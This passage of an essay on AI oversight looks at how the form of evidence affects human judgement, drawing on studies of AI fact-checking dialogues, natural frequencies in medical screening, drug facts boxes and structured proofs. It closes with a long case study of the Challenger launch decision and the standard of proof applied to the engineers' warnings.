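Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, tested this on 67 people over a month. Participants saw news headlines with pictures, some real and some generated by AI, and judged whether each was genuine. They then discussed each one with GPT-4o, which could search the web and followed a persuasive approach adapted from the conspiracy experiments. If they were wrong, it presented evidence and tried to change their minds. Afterwards they judged new items without help.

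With the AI's help, accuracy rose by 21% on average. Without it, accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, and the decline was largest for fakes. A separate measure, people's unaided performance before a session with the AI, did not change significantly. The conversations had corrected particular mistakes but had not taught people to spot new ones.

This is a small study, and each participant judged only a few new items at a time, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The AI was also unusually accurate, because the researchers had removed the six of 55 news items that it classified wrongly before the study began. Participants therefore had good reason to rely on it and little reason to practise. But overseers of a mostly truthful AI system would be in much the same position. If Rani and colleagues are right, the reliability of the human checker, on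 which the model by Zhang and colleagues depends, could fall over weeks of working with a system that is usually correct, leaving the overseer less prepared to catch its errors.

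## Medical risks, proofs and science texts: how form changes what readers understand

The evidence in the conspiracy conversations was easy to follow, but medical screening results are harder to interpret. A doctor can truthfully and plainly state every number a patient needs to interpret a test result, and the patient can still badly misunderstand what it means. Presenting the same numbers differently helps more people reach the right answer, though they are usually still a minority.

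### One test result in two forms

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, use a well-known problem about breast screening. For a forty-year-old woman who attends routine screening:

- the probability that she has breast cancer is 1%;
- if she has it, the probability of a positive mammogram is 80%;
- if she does not have it, the probability of a positive mammogram is 9.6%.

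One such woman has a positive mammogram. How likely is it that she has cancer?

The three statements contain everything the reader needs. The answer follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It divides the chance of having cancer and testing positive by the chance of testing positive for any reason:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.0080 / 0.1030 ≈ 7.8%

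About 92% of the women who test positive are therefore healthy. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite a 1982 report by David Eddy, in which 95 of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive test between 70% and 80%. Those physicians may have confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive, which is 80%, with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer, which is what the patient wants to know.

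Here are the same facts as counts. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies. They come from dividing up one group of people, so they preserve the size of each part. A reader given the percentages has to remember that the 9.6% applies to a group 99 times as large as the group the 80% applies to. The counts of 95 and 8 already reflect that difference, so a reader can get the right answer even after forgetting that the disease is rare.

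Both versions would satisfy a rule that demanded explicit argument, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

### How many people reach the right answer

In their first experiment, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student solved every problem twice, a week apart, in different forms. An answer counted only if the number was right and the student's written work showed a valid method.

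The researchers also varied how many facts they supplied. The shorter version of the screening problem gives only the chance of testing positive (10.3%) and the chance of both having cancer and testing positive (0.8%), or the equivalent counts, 103 and 8 out of every 1,000.

| Form of the numbers | Three facts | Two facts |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 16% | 28% |
| Natural frequencies | 46% | 50% |

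When problems were stated in probabilities, leaving out facts the reader did not need raised the success rate from 16% to 28%. This worked only because whoever wrote the problems already knew which two numbers mattered. Even so, shortening the problems helped less than changing the probabilities to counts.

Describing a group of people instead of one person does not have the same effect if the numbers are still percentages. In a second experiment, with 15 students, some problems used statements such as "1% of women have breast cancer" instead of one woman's chances. The students solved about 11% of those problems and 12% of the ones about a single person. Readers have to do the same calculation with the percentages in both versions.

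Frequencies helped doctors as well. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 8% of physicians came close to the right answer to the mammography problem when it was stated in probabilities, and 46% when it was stated in frequencies. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a course in which 160 gynaecologists learned to turn probabilities into natural frequencies. The share who could interpret a positive mammogram correctly rose from 21% before the course to 87% afterwards.

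Results from the whole field are less impressive. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, gave an early account of a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, which then covered 30 papers. Natural frequencies helped on average, but many people still failed. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report that in the later published version, an average of 4% of people solved the problems when given probabilities and 24% when given natural frequencies. About three quarters of readers therefore still got a wrong answer when the facts were complete and well presented.

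### Why most people still fail

In a study by Weber and colleagues, many students lost the benefit of natural frequencies by turning the counts back into probabilities before calculating. In one problem, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin and all 10 have fresh needle marks, as do 190 of the people who are not addicted. So 10 of the 200 people with fresh needle marks, or 5%, are addicted. A student who converts these counts into percentages needs Bayes' theorem to get the same answer.

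Weber and colleagues blame habit. German schools teach probability with fractions and percentages, and students may think that counting people is not proper mathematics. The researchers compare this to an experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, in which people learned a complicated way to measure water with three jars and then kept using it on problems with a much easier solution.

Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, studied 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. A better format may therefore do little for the overseers who most need help.

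The words around the numbers may matter even more. In *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024) ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults. They reworded medical problems from earlier research without changing the counts. In one original problem, about Down syndrome, readers are first told that a positive test is not certain even when the unborn child has the condition, and then that "12 of every 15 such women" will test positive. The new wording drops the remark about certainty and names both groups in full, as 12 women with a positive result out of the 15 whose child has Down syndrome. It then introduces the false alarms with "In addition to those 12 women", which hints that the reader should add the two numbers. The researchers also rewrote the question so that its order matched the blanks in the answer, "__ out of __".

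The table gives the share of people who found the exact answer in six of the experiments.

| Experiment | Probabilities | Frequencies, usual wording | Frequencies, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 1.0% | 11.2% |
| 2 | not tested | 1.9% | 9.6% |
| 4 | not tested | 1.5% | 27.6% |
| 5 | not tested | 1.9% | 21.1% |
| 6 | not tested | 4.0% | 22.7% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 13.4% |

With the usual wording, frequencies hardly helped. We cannot tell from Experiment 1 whether the counts contributed to the improvement, because the version with probabilities kept the old wording. Experiment 6 gives better evidence, because a third set of participants read the new wording with frequencies that were not subdivisions of one group, and only 4.3% of them succeeded. Readers apparently needed both the right counts and clear sentences.

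In Experiment 5, 86.7% of participants solved an arithmetic problem correctly, although most failed the medical one, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Using only the new description of the facts raised success from 1.9% to 11.2%, and using only the new question raised it to 6.0%.

Two other aids helped much less. In Experiment 2, Sirota and colleagues kept the usual wording of a problem about a genetic test for diabetes but told one group that healthy people can test positive because some of the gene changes the test detects are harmless. Only 3.5% of that group found the answer. When the question asked about the same people the problem had described, rather than a new sample, 3.1% found it. Readers in these experiments did better when they were told exactly which people each number referred to and what to do with it. Explicit argument already requires something close to this, so a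 system could provide it without breaking the rule.

The correct answer in Experiment 1 was 95 out of 5,045, or 1.9%. People who saw probabilities typically missed it by 53 percentage points, while those who saw frequencies in the usual wording typically missed it by only 1.2 points. But very few of this second group had understood the problem. Of the 84 people whose answers fell between 1% and 2%, two were right and 70 had repeated the share of the whole population with diabetes, 100 out of 10,000. An overseer who makes this mistake will look well informed until they meet a case in which a positive test means the patient is probably ill.

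These experiments asked people to work out the answer. An overseer would normally receive the answer along with the argument, and checking that 8 out of 103 follows from the counts must be easier than thinking of the division. So a 24% success rate does not mean that 76% of overseers would reject a true claim. But someone who expects a figure near 80% has a strong reason to suspect a mistake when the system's answer is 8%, as the depot manager did with the two delivery firms.

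The size of the problem also depends on the overseer's training. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, put the usual success rate with frequencies at 20% to 50%, depending on the task. They note that training improves results with probabilities too, and that diagrams help by showing which group each number belongs to. They also cite their own unpublished work, in which mathematically trained people did well on difficult probability problems. A format rule that helps the public might therefore not help a statistician.

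### A bare table of drug effects

Natural frequencies help a reader combine facts, but patients choosing a drug often haven't been given the important facts in a usable form. The American physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed the drug facts box to fix this. It is a one-page table that shows how people fared on a drug and on a placebo (a sugar pill), with benefits and harms side by side. It doesn't include a story, a picture of a happy patient or a recommendation.

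Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues tested the box in two randomized trials published in 2009. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* reports that in one trial, 231 adults aged 35 to 70 saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, with the box replacing the usual page of small print for some of them. One drug was clearly better than the other. Woloshin says in WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* that about 30% of people chose the better drug after seeing the standard information, compared with 68% of those who saw the boxes.

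The other trial concerned drugs that prevent heart attacks. Dartmouth Medicine reports that 72% of people with the box correctly identified how much the drug Concor reduced the risk, compared with 9% of the control group. In the control group, 65% thought the benefit was at least ten times its actual size.

This is good evidence that plain, impersonal presentation can help people choose, and it counts against the idea that laypeople need a persuasive story before they will act on numbers. But the trials did not compare two versions of the same content. Schwartz told WNYC that official drug labels sometimes omit how well the drug works. If the control group never saw that figure, its members had to guess, and a better layout would not have helped. *Risk communication in tables versus text* raises the same objection to a later experiment, which compared the box with a long official leaflet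 containing different information, and notes that most studies of such boxes had no control with the same content. It also cites a comparison of five visual formats in which people understood tables and flow diagrams best.

So the box removed material that got in the reader's way and added numbers that the reader needed. The numbers may well have mattered more. An overseer who hears that "bare facts worked" in these trials should remember that the box contained more of the relevant facts than the advertisement did.

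Suppose that 8% of people taking a drug get headaches, as do 7% of people taking a placebo (both figures are invented). A leaflet that lists only the 8%, with no placebo column, is truthful, but most readers will wrongly conclude that the drug caused the headaches. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* compared the standard leaflet with three alternatives, including versions of the drug facts box. Its search of 5,644 records found no earlier research on whether leaflet readers can tell which symptoms a drug causes.

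### Stories and attractive details

Restricting AI systems to explicit argument rules out stories. Mar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and Comprehension of Narrative Versus Expository Texts*, combined the results of earlier experiments and concluded that people understand stories more easily than essays and remember them better. Some of the difference may come from the content, since stories tend to be about people and their motives, which readers already know how to think about. Even so, banning narrative would take away a form that readers find easy.

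Whether a story helps an overseer depends on what the overseer has to decide. In the screening example, a true story could describe a woman whose mammogram caught a cancer early (one of the 8) or a woman who spent weeks in fear before a second test cleared her (one of the 95). Readers would understand and remember both stories, but they wouldn't learn from either how common each outcome is. To give the right impression through stories alone, an adviser would have to tell the second kind about twelve times as often as the first.

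Interesting details can also make an explanation worse. Harp and Mayer (1998), in *How Seductive Details Do Their Damage*, had students read about how lightning forms. Some versions included vivid but irrelevant material, such as accounts of people struck by lightning. Students who read those versions remembered less of the explanation and did worse on questions that required them to apply it. A ban on ornament would have helped these students understand the explanation, as well as removing a possible source of bias. The surgeon comparison in the depot example is different because it shares the structure of the argument it illustrates. A writer can judge whether a detail belongs by asking which step of the argument it explains.

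### Proofs in levels

Mathematical proofs are among the most explicit forms of argument, but students find them notoriously hard to read. In the 1980s the mathematics educator Uri Leron proposed writing them in levels, with the main idea at the top and the details in the levels below.

Take the proof that there are infinitely many primes. A conventional version starts with a list of primes, multiplies them together, adds 1, and shows that the result has a prime factor missing from the list. The reader learns only at the end why anyone would add 1. A version in levels would start like this:

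1. Given any finite list of primes, we will construct a number whose prime factors are all missing from the list. So no finite list contains every prime.
2. To construct it, multiply the primes on the list and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them is a factor.

With the list 2, 3 and 5, the construction gives 31, which is a new prime. Both versions contain the same steps, but the second includes an explanation of what they are for.

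Fuller and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, tested whether structured proofs help students. Students who read them were better at recognising a good summary of the argument but showed no clear advantage on other questions about it. Some complained that the proofs jumped around, because they had to look in several places to piece together one line of reasoning.

Dividing an argument into labelled parts may not make it easier to check. An overview helps readers see where an argument is going, but to find a faulty step they may need the steps in order, with each depending on the last. Kirchner and colleagues measured how well people could judge model-written mathematics. The proof experiments suggest that this kind of measurement is necessary, because a layout that seems clearer to its designer may not be clearer to readers.

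### When a text is too easy

Text that is easy to understand can also make readers overconfident. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) gave laypeople real science articles, some written for the public and some for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement of them than after reading the expert ones. The researchers argue that an easy text can make readers forget how much they depend on people who know the subject.

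Part of this effect may be reasonable. A reader who understands a claim has more basis for an opinion than one who doesn't, and articles for the public differ from articles for experts in content as well as difficulty. But popular articles usually leave out disputes over method and conflicting results, which readers need to judge the claim. Readers understand the conclusion and mistake this for being able to assess it. In oversight, that mistake would lead overseers to accept more false claims as well as more true ones. Similarly, the people who chatted with AI persuaders about politics felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

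The screening problem shows how an easy text could do this without making a false statement. "Mammograms find eight out of ten breast cancers" is true in the example and simpler than any of the versions above. But it doesn't tell readers that most positive results are false alarms, and it gives them no sense that anything is missing. Readers who struggled with the three percentages would at least know that they hadn't understood.

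AI models can now simplify difficult texts in seconds, and researchers have begun to test how well readers understand the results. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to read either original texts or versions simplified by a Google model. Readers of the simplified versions answered more questions correctly, with the largest gains on biomedical research.

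*Are LLM-Generated Plain Language Summaries Truly Understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written summaries of medical research with summaries written by people. Readers rated the two kinds about equally, but they answered questions better after reading the human ones. A developer who rewarded a model for summaries that readers called clear would therefore have had no reason to correct the weaker kind. The two studies are consistent, because an AI summary can be easier than the original text and still teach less than a summary by a skilled writer.

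Neither result shows whether readers become better at rejecting false claims, since that would take a comparison of sound and unsound arguments.

### Aids that do not depend on the conclusion

Dow's narrower rule allows style to direct attention and help understanding, but not to influence the verdict. A rule-maker can come closer to drawing that distinction for numbers than for speeches, because they can check whether the same format would present the opposite result equally well.

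Natural frequencies do fairly well by this standard. If the screening test gave only 2 false alarms among the 990 healthy women, the same layout would show 8 cancers among 10 positive results, and the reader would rightly conclude that a positive result was alarming. The format also makes some lies harder to tell. An adviser who claimed that 80 of the 103 women with positive results had cancer would contradict the earlier statement that only 10 women in the whole group have it.

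But an adviser can choose which counts to give. "Eight of the ten women with cancer tested positive" is true and uses whole numbers, but it can lead readers to the same mistake as the 80%. A rule that required frequencies would also have to specify, before the adviser starts writing, that the adviser give the number of people who test positive and how many of them have the disease.

A drug facts box must have the same columns whether or not the drug works, and it lists harms next to benefits. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, an article co-written by Woloshin, reproduces a box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The box shows that the two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful advantage over a placebo in memory, reasoning or daily functioning, and it gives figures for brain swelling and bleeding. A seller could not use that layout to make the drug look good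 without changing the numbers.

Stories and easy wording offer no such protection, since a writer can fit either to any conclusion. They may still be worth allowing when the overseer also has the table and can compare the story with the counts. A fixed table works best for questions that come up repeatedly, such as whether a drug is better than a placebo. For a new question, no one will have worked out which rows the table needs, and the AI system that has the answer may be the only one able to identify them.

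## The Challenger launch decision: a true warning that did not meet the standard of proof

Barnes and Christiano were worried about cases in which experts have good grounds for a belief but can't write out an argument that would satisfy anyone else. These are harder than the medical examples, in which somebody knew the right answer and only had to present it well. The best-known example of the harder kind is the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a telephone conference on the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in the cold, and their managers overruled them before midnight. The next day the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

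### What the engineers argued

Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed the joints between them with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. Hot gas that got past both could burn through the side of the rocket. Engineers called a leak past a ring "blow-by". The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol calculated that the rings had been at about 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985.

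That flight was the engineers' main evidence. Roger Boisjoly had inspected the boosters afterwards. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the grease between the rings was as black as coal, over arcs of 80 degrees in one joint and 110 degrees in another. This meant that gas had got past the primary ring in both joints.

During the conference he presented two charts. The first, which he had already presented in Washington, was about timing. During the first 170 milliseconds of ignition, the back-up ring could still seal if the primary ring failed. After that the joint opened, and the back-up became unreliable. In the second, written by hand, he explained why cold mattered. Cold rubber is harder and cold grease is thicker, so the primary ring would take longer to seal, and the back-up might not be needed until it was too late for it to seal reliably.

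This was an explicit argument, with premises and steps that anyone on the call could question. But when someone asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he said, "I couldn't quantify it." He knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness" compared with earlier flights. Someone then pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had suffered blow-by with its rings at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the January blow-by was much worse. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, finished by recommending that NASA not launch with the rings below 53°F.

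### How Thiokol reversed its advice

Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, replied that none of this changed the reasoning that had justified earlier shuttle flights. George Hardy, a senior engineer there, said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty.

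During the break, Boisjoly's colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the blackened grease. Both men gave up when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the primary ring could lose three times as much material as on the worst earlier flight and still seal, and that the back-up ring would seal if the primary did not.

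The factor of three gave the case for launch a number, which Boisjoly had been unable to supply for his own case. But it described how much damage a ring could survive, and he feared that the ring would not seal in time. The claim about the back-up ring did address his fear, but it assumed that the back-up ring would seal, which his second chart had put in doubt.

When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the engineers' objection.

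### Why the concern did not count

In the years before the launch, whenever a shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers judged the damage acceptable, and each safe return seemed to confirm that they were right. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance. She uses it to explain the launch decision and rejects the idea that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives. By 1986, anyone who thought the rings were dangerous had to overturn a long series of official findings.

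The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle, gives the fullest account of what evidence could have changed the decision. Vaughan joined the investigation and wrote a chapter of the report, as she describes in *NASA Revisited* (2006). According to the Board, NASA held the Challenger engineers to its "usual quantitative standard of proof" and ignored their qualitative evidence that the launch would be outside all previous experience. The Board thought that with so much unknown and lives at immediate risk, managers should have accepted qualitative and even intuitive evidence.

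The Columbia engineers had a purer form of the same problem. A large piece of foam had hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and they asked for satellite pictures to see how bad the damage was. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which meant showing that the shuttle was in danger, and the engineers couldn't do that without the pictures.

A strict standard can also keep people from speaking. Some engineers in the Challenger conference had important information but said nothing, because they had not worked on the O-rings recently or assumed that others had better data. Thiokol engineers who still objected at the end later testified that they lacked the numbers to press their case. When people stay silent, managers never receive the evidence, which is a separate problem from failing to understand it.

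Still, the warning had experimental support. In early 1985 Thompson had squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) report that the rubber kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and lost it for more than ten minutes at 50°F. These results were alarming because the seal has only a fraction of a second to work. But they did not give the probability that a joint would fail in flight, and other evidence conflicted with them. Most flights had come back without trouble, and Thiokol had fired four boosters on the ground with rings at 47°F to 50°F, and all the rings had held. NASA officials later said they had rejected the engineers' advice because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. That criticism of the argument was fair, but conflicting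 evidence about whether a seal will work is a poor reason to trust the seal.

### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argues in *Visual Explanations* that the engineers had a convincing case and presented it badly. They sent 13 charts, none of which plotted O-ring damage against temperature. They gave temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights and left out the flights without damage, so nobody could see whether cold flights had done worse than warm ones. Tufte plotted a damage score against temperature and claims that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing the graph. The experiments on medical statistics make it plausible that a better layout would have helped, but nobody has tested his graph on people in the managers' position.

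Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures and other data, but he had received nothing. They also say that the graph plots the wrong things. Its damage score combines erosion of the rings with blow-by, while the engineers were worried about blow-by. Its temperature scale mixes calculated ring temperatures with air temperatures, which can differ widely. On the January 1985 flight, the air was at 64°F when the rings were at 53°F.

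Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in this paper, but its point about the missing data is strong and refutes Tufte's charge that the engineers were incompetent. It doesn't refute Tufte's point about the flights without damage. If NASA had supplied the temperatures, a graph of all 24 flights would have been better evidence than a comparison of two. Even so, the coldest flight on the graph would have been at 53°F, and the managers would have had to guess what would happen at more than 20 degrees below that.

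Robison and colleagues also say the engineers claimed only that it was reckless to fly so far outside their experience with a seal they did not understand, not that cold caused the blow-by. But Boisjoly testified that he tried to convince the managers that temperature made a difference, so he seems to have used both arguments. The argument about experience was easier to defend because two flights are weak evidence of a trend, as Robison and colleagues concede.

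The engineers had also argued for a weaker restriction than they thought necessary. According to Robison and colleagues, they believed that no shuttle should fly at any temperature until someone had found and fixed the fault. They had lost that argument in August 1985, when NASA decided to keep flying during a redesign, so they had to name a minimum temperature. They chose 53°F because it was the lowest they had experience with. Mulloy could then reasonably ask why the boosters should be safe at 53°F and unsafe just below it.

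Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had an argument against launching that did not depend on 53°F. He understood that the boosters were qualified only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F. If so, a launch at 26°F would break an existing limit, and nobody had to estimate the chance of failure. McDonald made this point to Mulloy during Thiokol's private discussion, when the managers in Utah could not hear him. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this reading was absurd, because so much propellant would barely cool in a few hours even at 100 degrees below zero.

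### Schedule pressure and the burden of proof

A simpler explanation is that NASA wanted to launch and Thiokol wanted to please NASA. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their advice at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy admitted he may have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He said he was objecting to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

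Schedule pressure only partly explains the decision. Hardy said he would not overrule Thiokol, so its managers could have stopped the launch by repeating their original recommendation not to launch. NASA had also delayed flights to fix other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, when it considered them clearly dangerous. In Vaughan's account, the schedule affected decisions partly through the standard of proof, because NASA would stop a launch for a clear danger but would not delay one to investigate an ambiguous danger properly.

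The burden of proof matters more than the standard. The standard sets how strong the evidence must be, while the burden determines who loses if nobody's evidence is strong enough. Normally Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that evening that the motor would not work, and could not. He realised only days later that the burden had switched. But another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, said the conference had felt much like an ordinary readiness review.

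If the burden of proof did shift, the engineers had an almost impossible task. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had not failed. If Boisjoly had "proved" that they all would, he would have been wrong. The risk had in fact become too high, but one launch could not prove or disprove that.

NASA could not have met the same standard. Mulloy cited two laboratory tests at 30°F in which an O-ring had sealed, but the coldest test he knew of that included the putty protecting the rings was at 40°F. If NASA had needed quantified proof that the whole joint was safe at 26°F, it would not have launched Challenger. So a rule that admits only demonstrable claims favours whichever decision people will take if nobody can prove anything, which is not always the reckless one.

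### Feynman's glass of ice water

At a televised hearing on 11 February 1986, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a small clamp and put it in a glass of ice water. When he took it out and released the clamp, the rubber did not spring back for several seconds. The demonstration became the most famous moment of the inquiry, and it is hard to say whether it was evidence, an aid to understanding or a rhetorical device.

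The demonstration was evidence, since the rubber might have sprung back. But it supported only one premise, that the rubber recovers slowly at 32°F. Slow recovery alone doesn't show that the joint would fail, because in a real booster the gas pressure may help push the ring into place. Thompson's plate tests had already provided better evidence for the same premise, with measurements at three temperatures. A second clamp in warm water would have been a useful comparison, since Thompson had found the rubber slow even at 75°F.

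Feynman's version was far easier to understand. Two weeks later, Boisjoly told the commission that using a cold O-ring was like shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. Listeners had to trust that his comparison was fair, but anyone watching Feynman could see the rubber stay flat. The cameras and Feynman's fame as a Nobel prizewinner probably made his demonstration somewhat more persuasive than the evidence justified.

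Mulloy could have given an equally persuasive demonstration for the other side by repeating one of his tests at 30°F for the cameras, with the pressure rising as it does in a motor and the ring sealing perfectly. Viewers might have concluded that cold was harmless. When he described these tests, the astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the commission, asked whether he had used an actual joint, and he had not. A demonstration lets people see that a premise is true, but they may need someone like Ride to tell them what it leaves out.

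### How much one true warning can show

On the morning of the launch, NASA received another warning that nobody could quantify. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, worried that ice on the launch tower and platform might break loose and damage the orbiter. Its managers said they had no experience of such conditions and could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, thought serious damage was unlikely but could not prove that it wouldn't happen. NASA went ahead, and the commission found that the ice had played no part in the accident.

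Both companies said that the launch was outside their experience and that they could not show it was safe. A standard that let one warning stop the launch would have let the other stop it too. Rockwell had reason for concern, since the commission also thought the cold and the ice made launching inadvisable, and one flight without ice damage is weak evidence that the risk was small. But some warnings of this kind must be unfounded, and managers cannot tell which ones from the wording.

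Challenger is famous because the engineers were right. Shuttle missions routinely had many anomalies, and commissions don't investigate flights that land safely after an engineer felt uneasy about them. To judge the standard of proof, we would need to know how often unquantified warnings were right across all flights, including those that NASA delayed unnecessarily.

How loose the standard should be also depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed warning. Suppose one such warning in fifty is right (an invented figure). Acting on all of them would mean 49 needless delays for each accident avoided. Delays of a day each would be worth accepting to save seven lives, but if each warning grounded the shuttle for months, NASA could hardly fly.

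The two sides on 27 January seem to have had different delays in mind. In a first call that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or later the next day. By the evening its engineers were proposing a minimum launch temperature of 53°F, which Mulloy took as a permanent rule that might stop launches until spring. NASA could have waited for a warmer day and asked for the missing temperature data in the meantime, without settling the rule that night.
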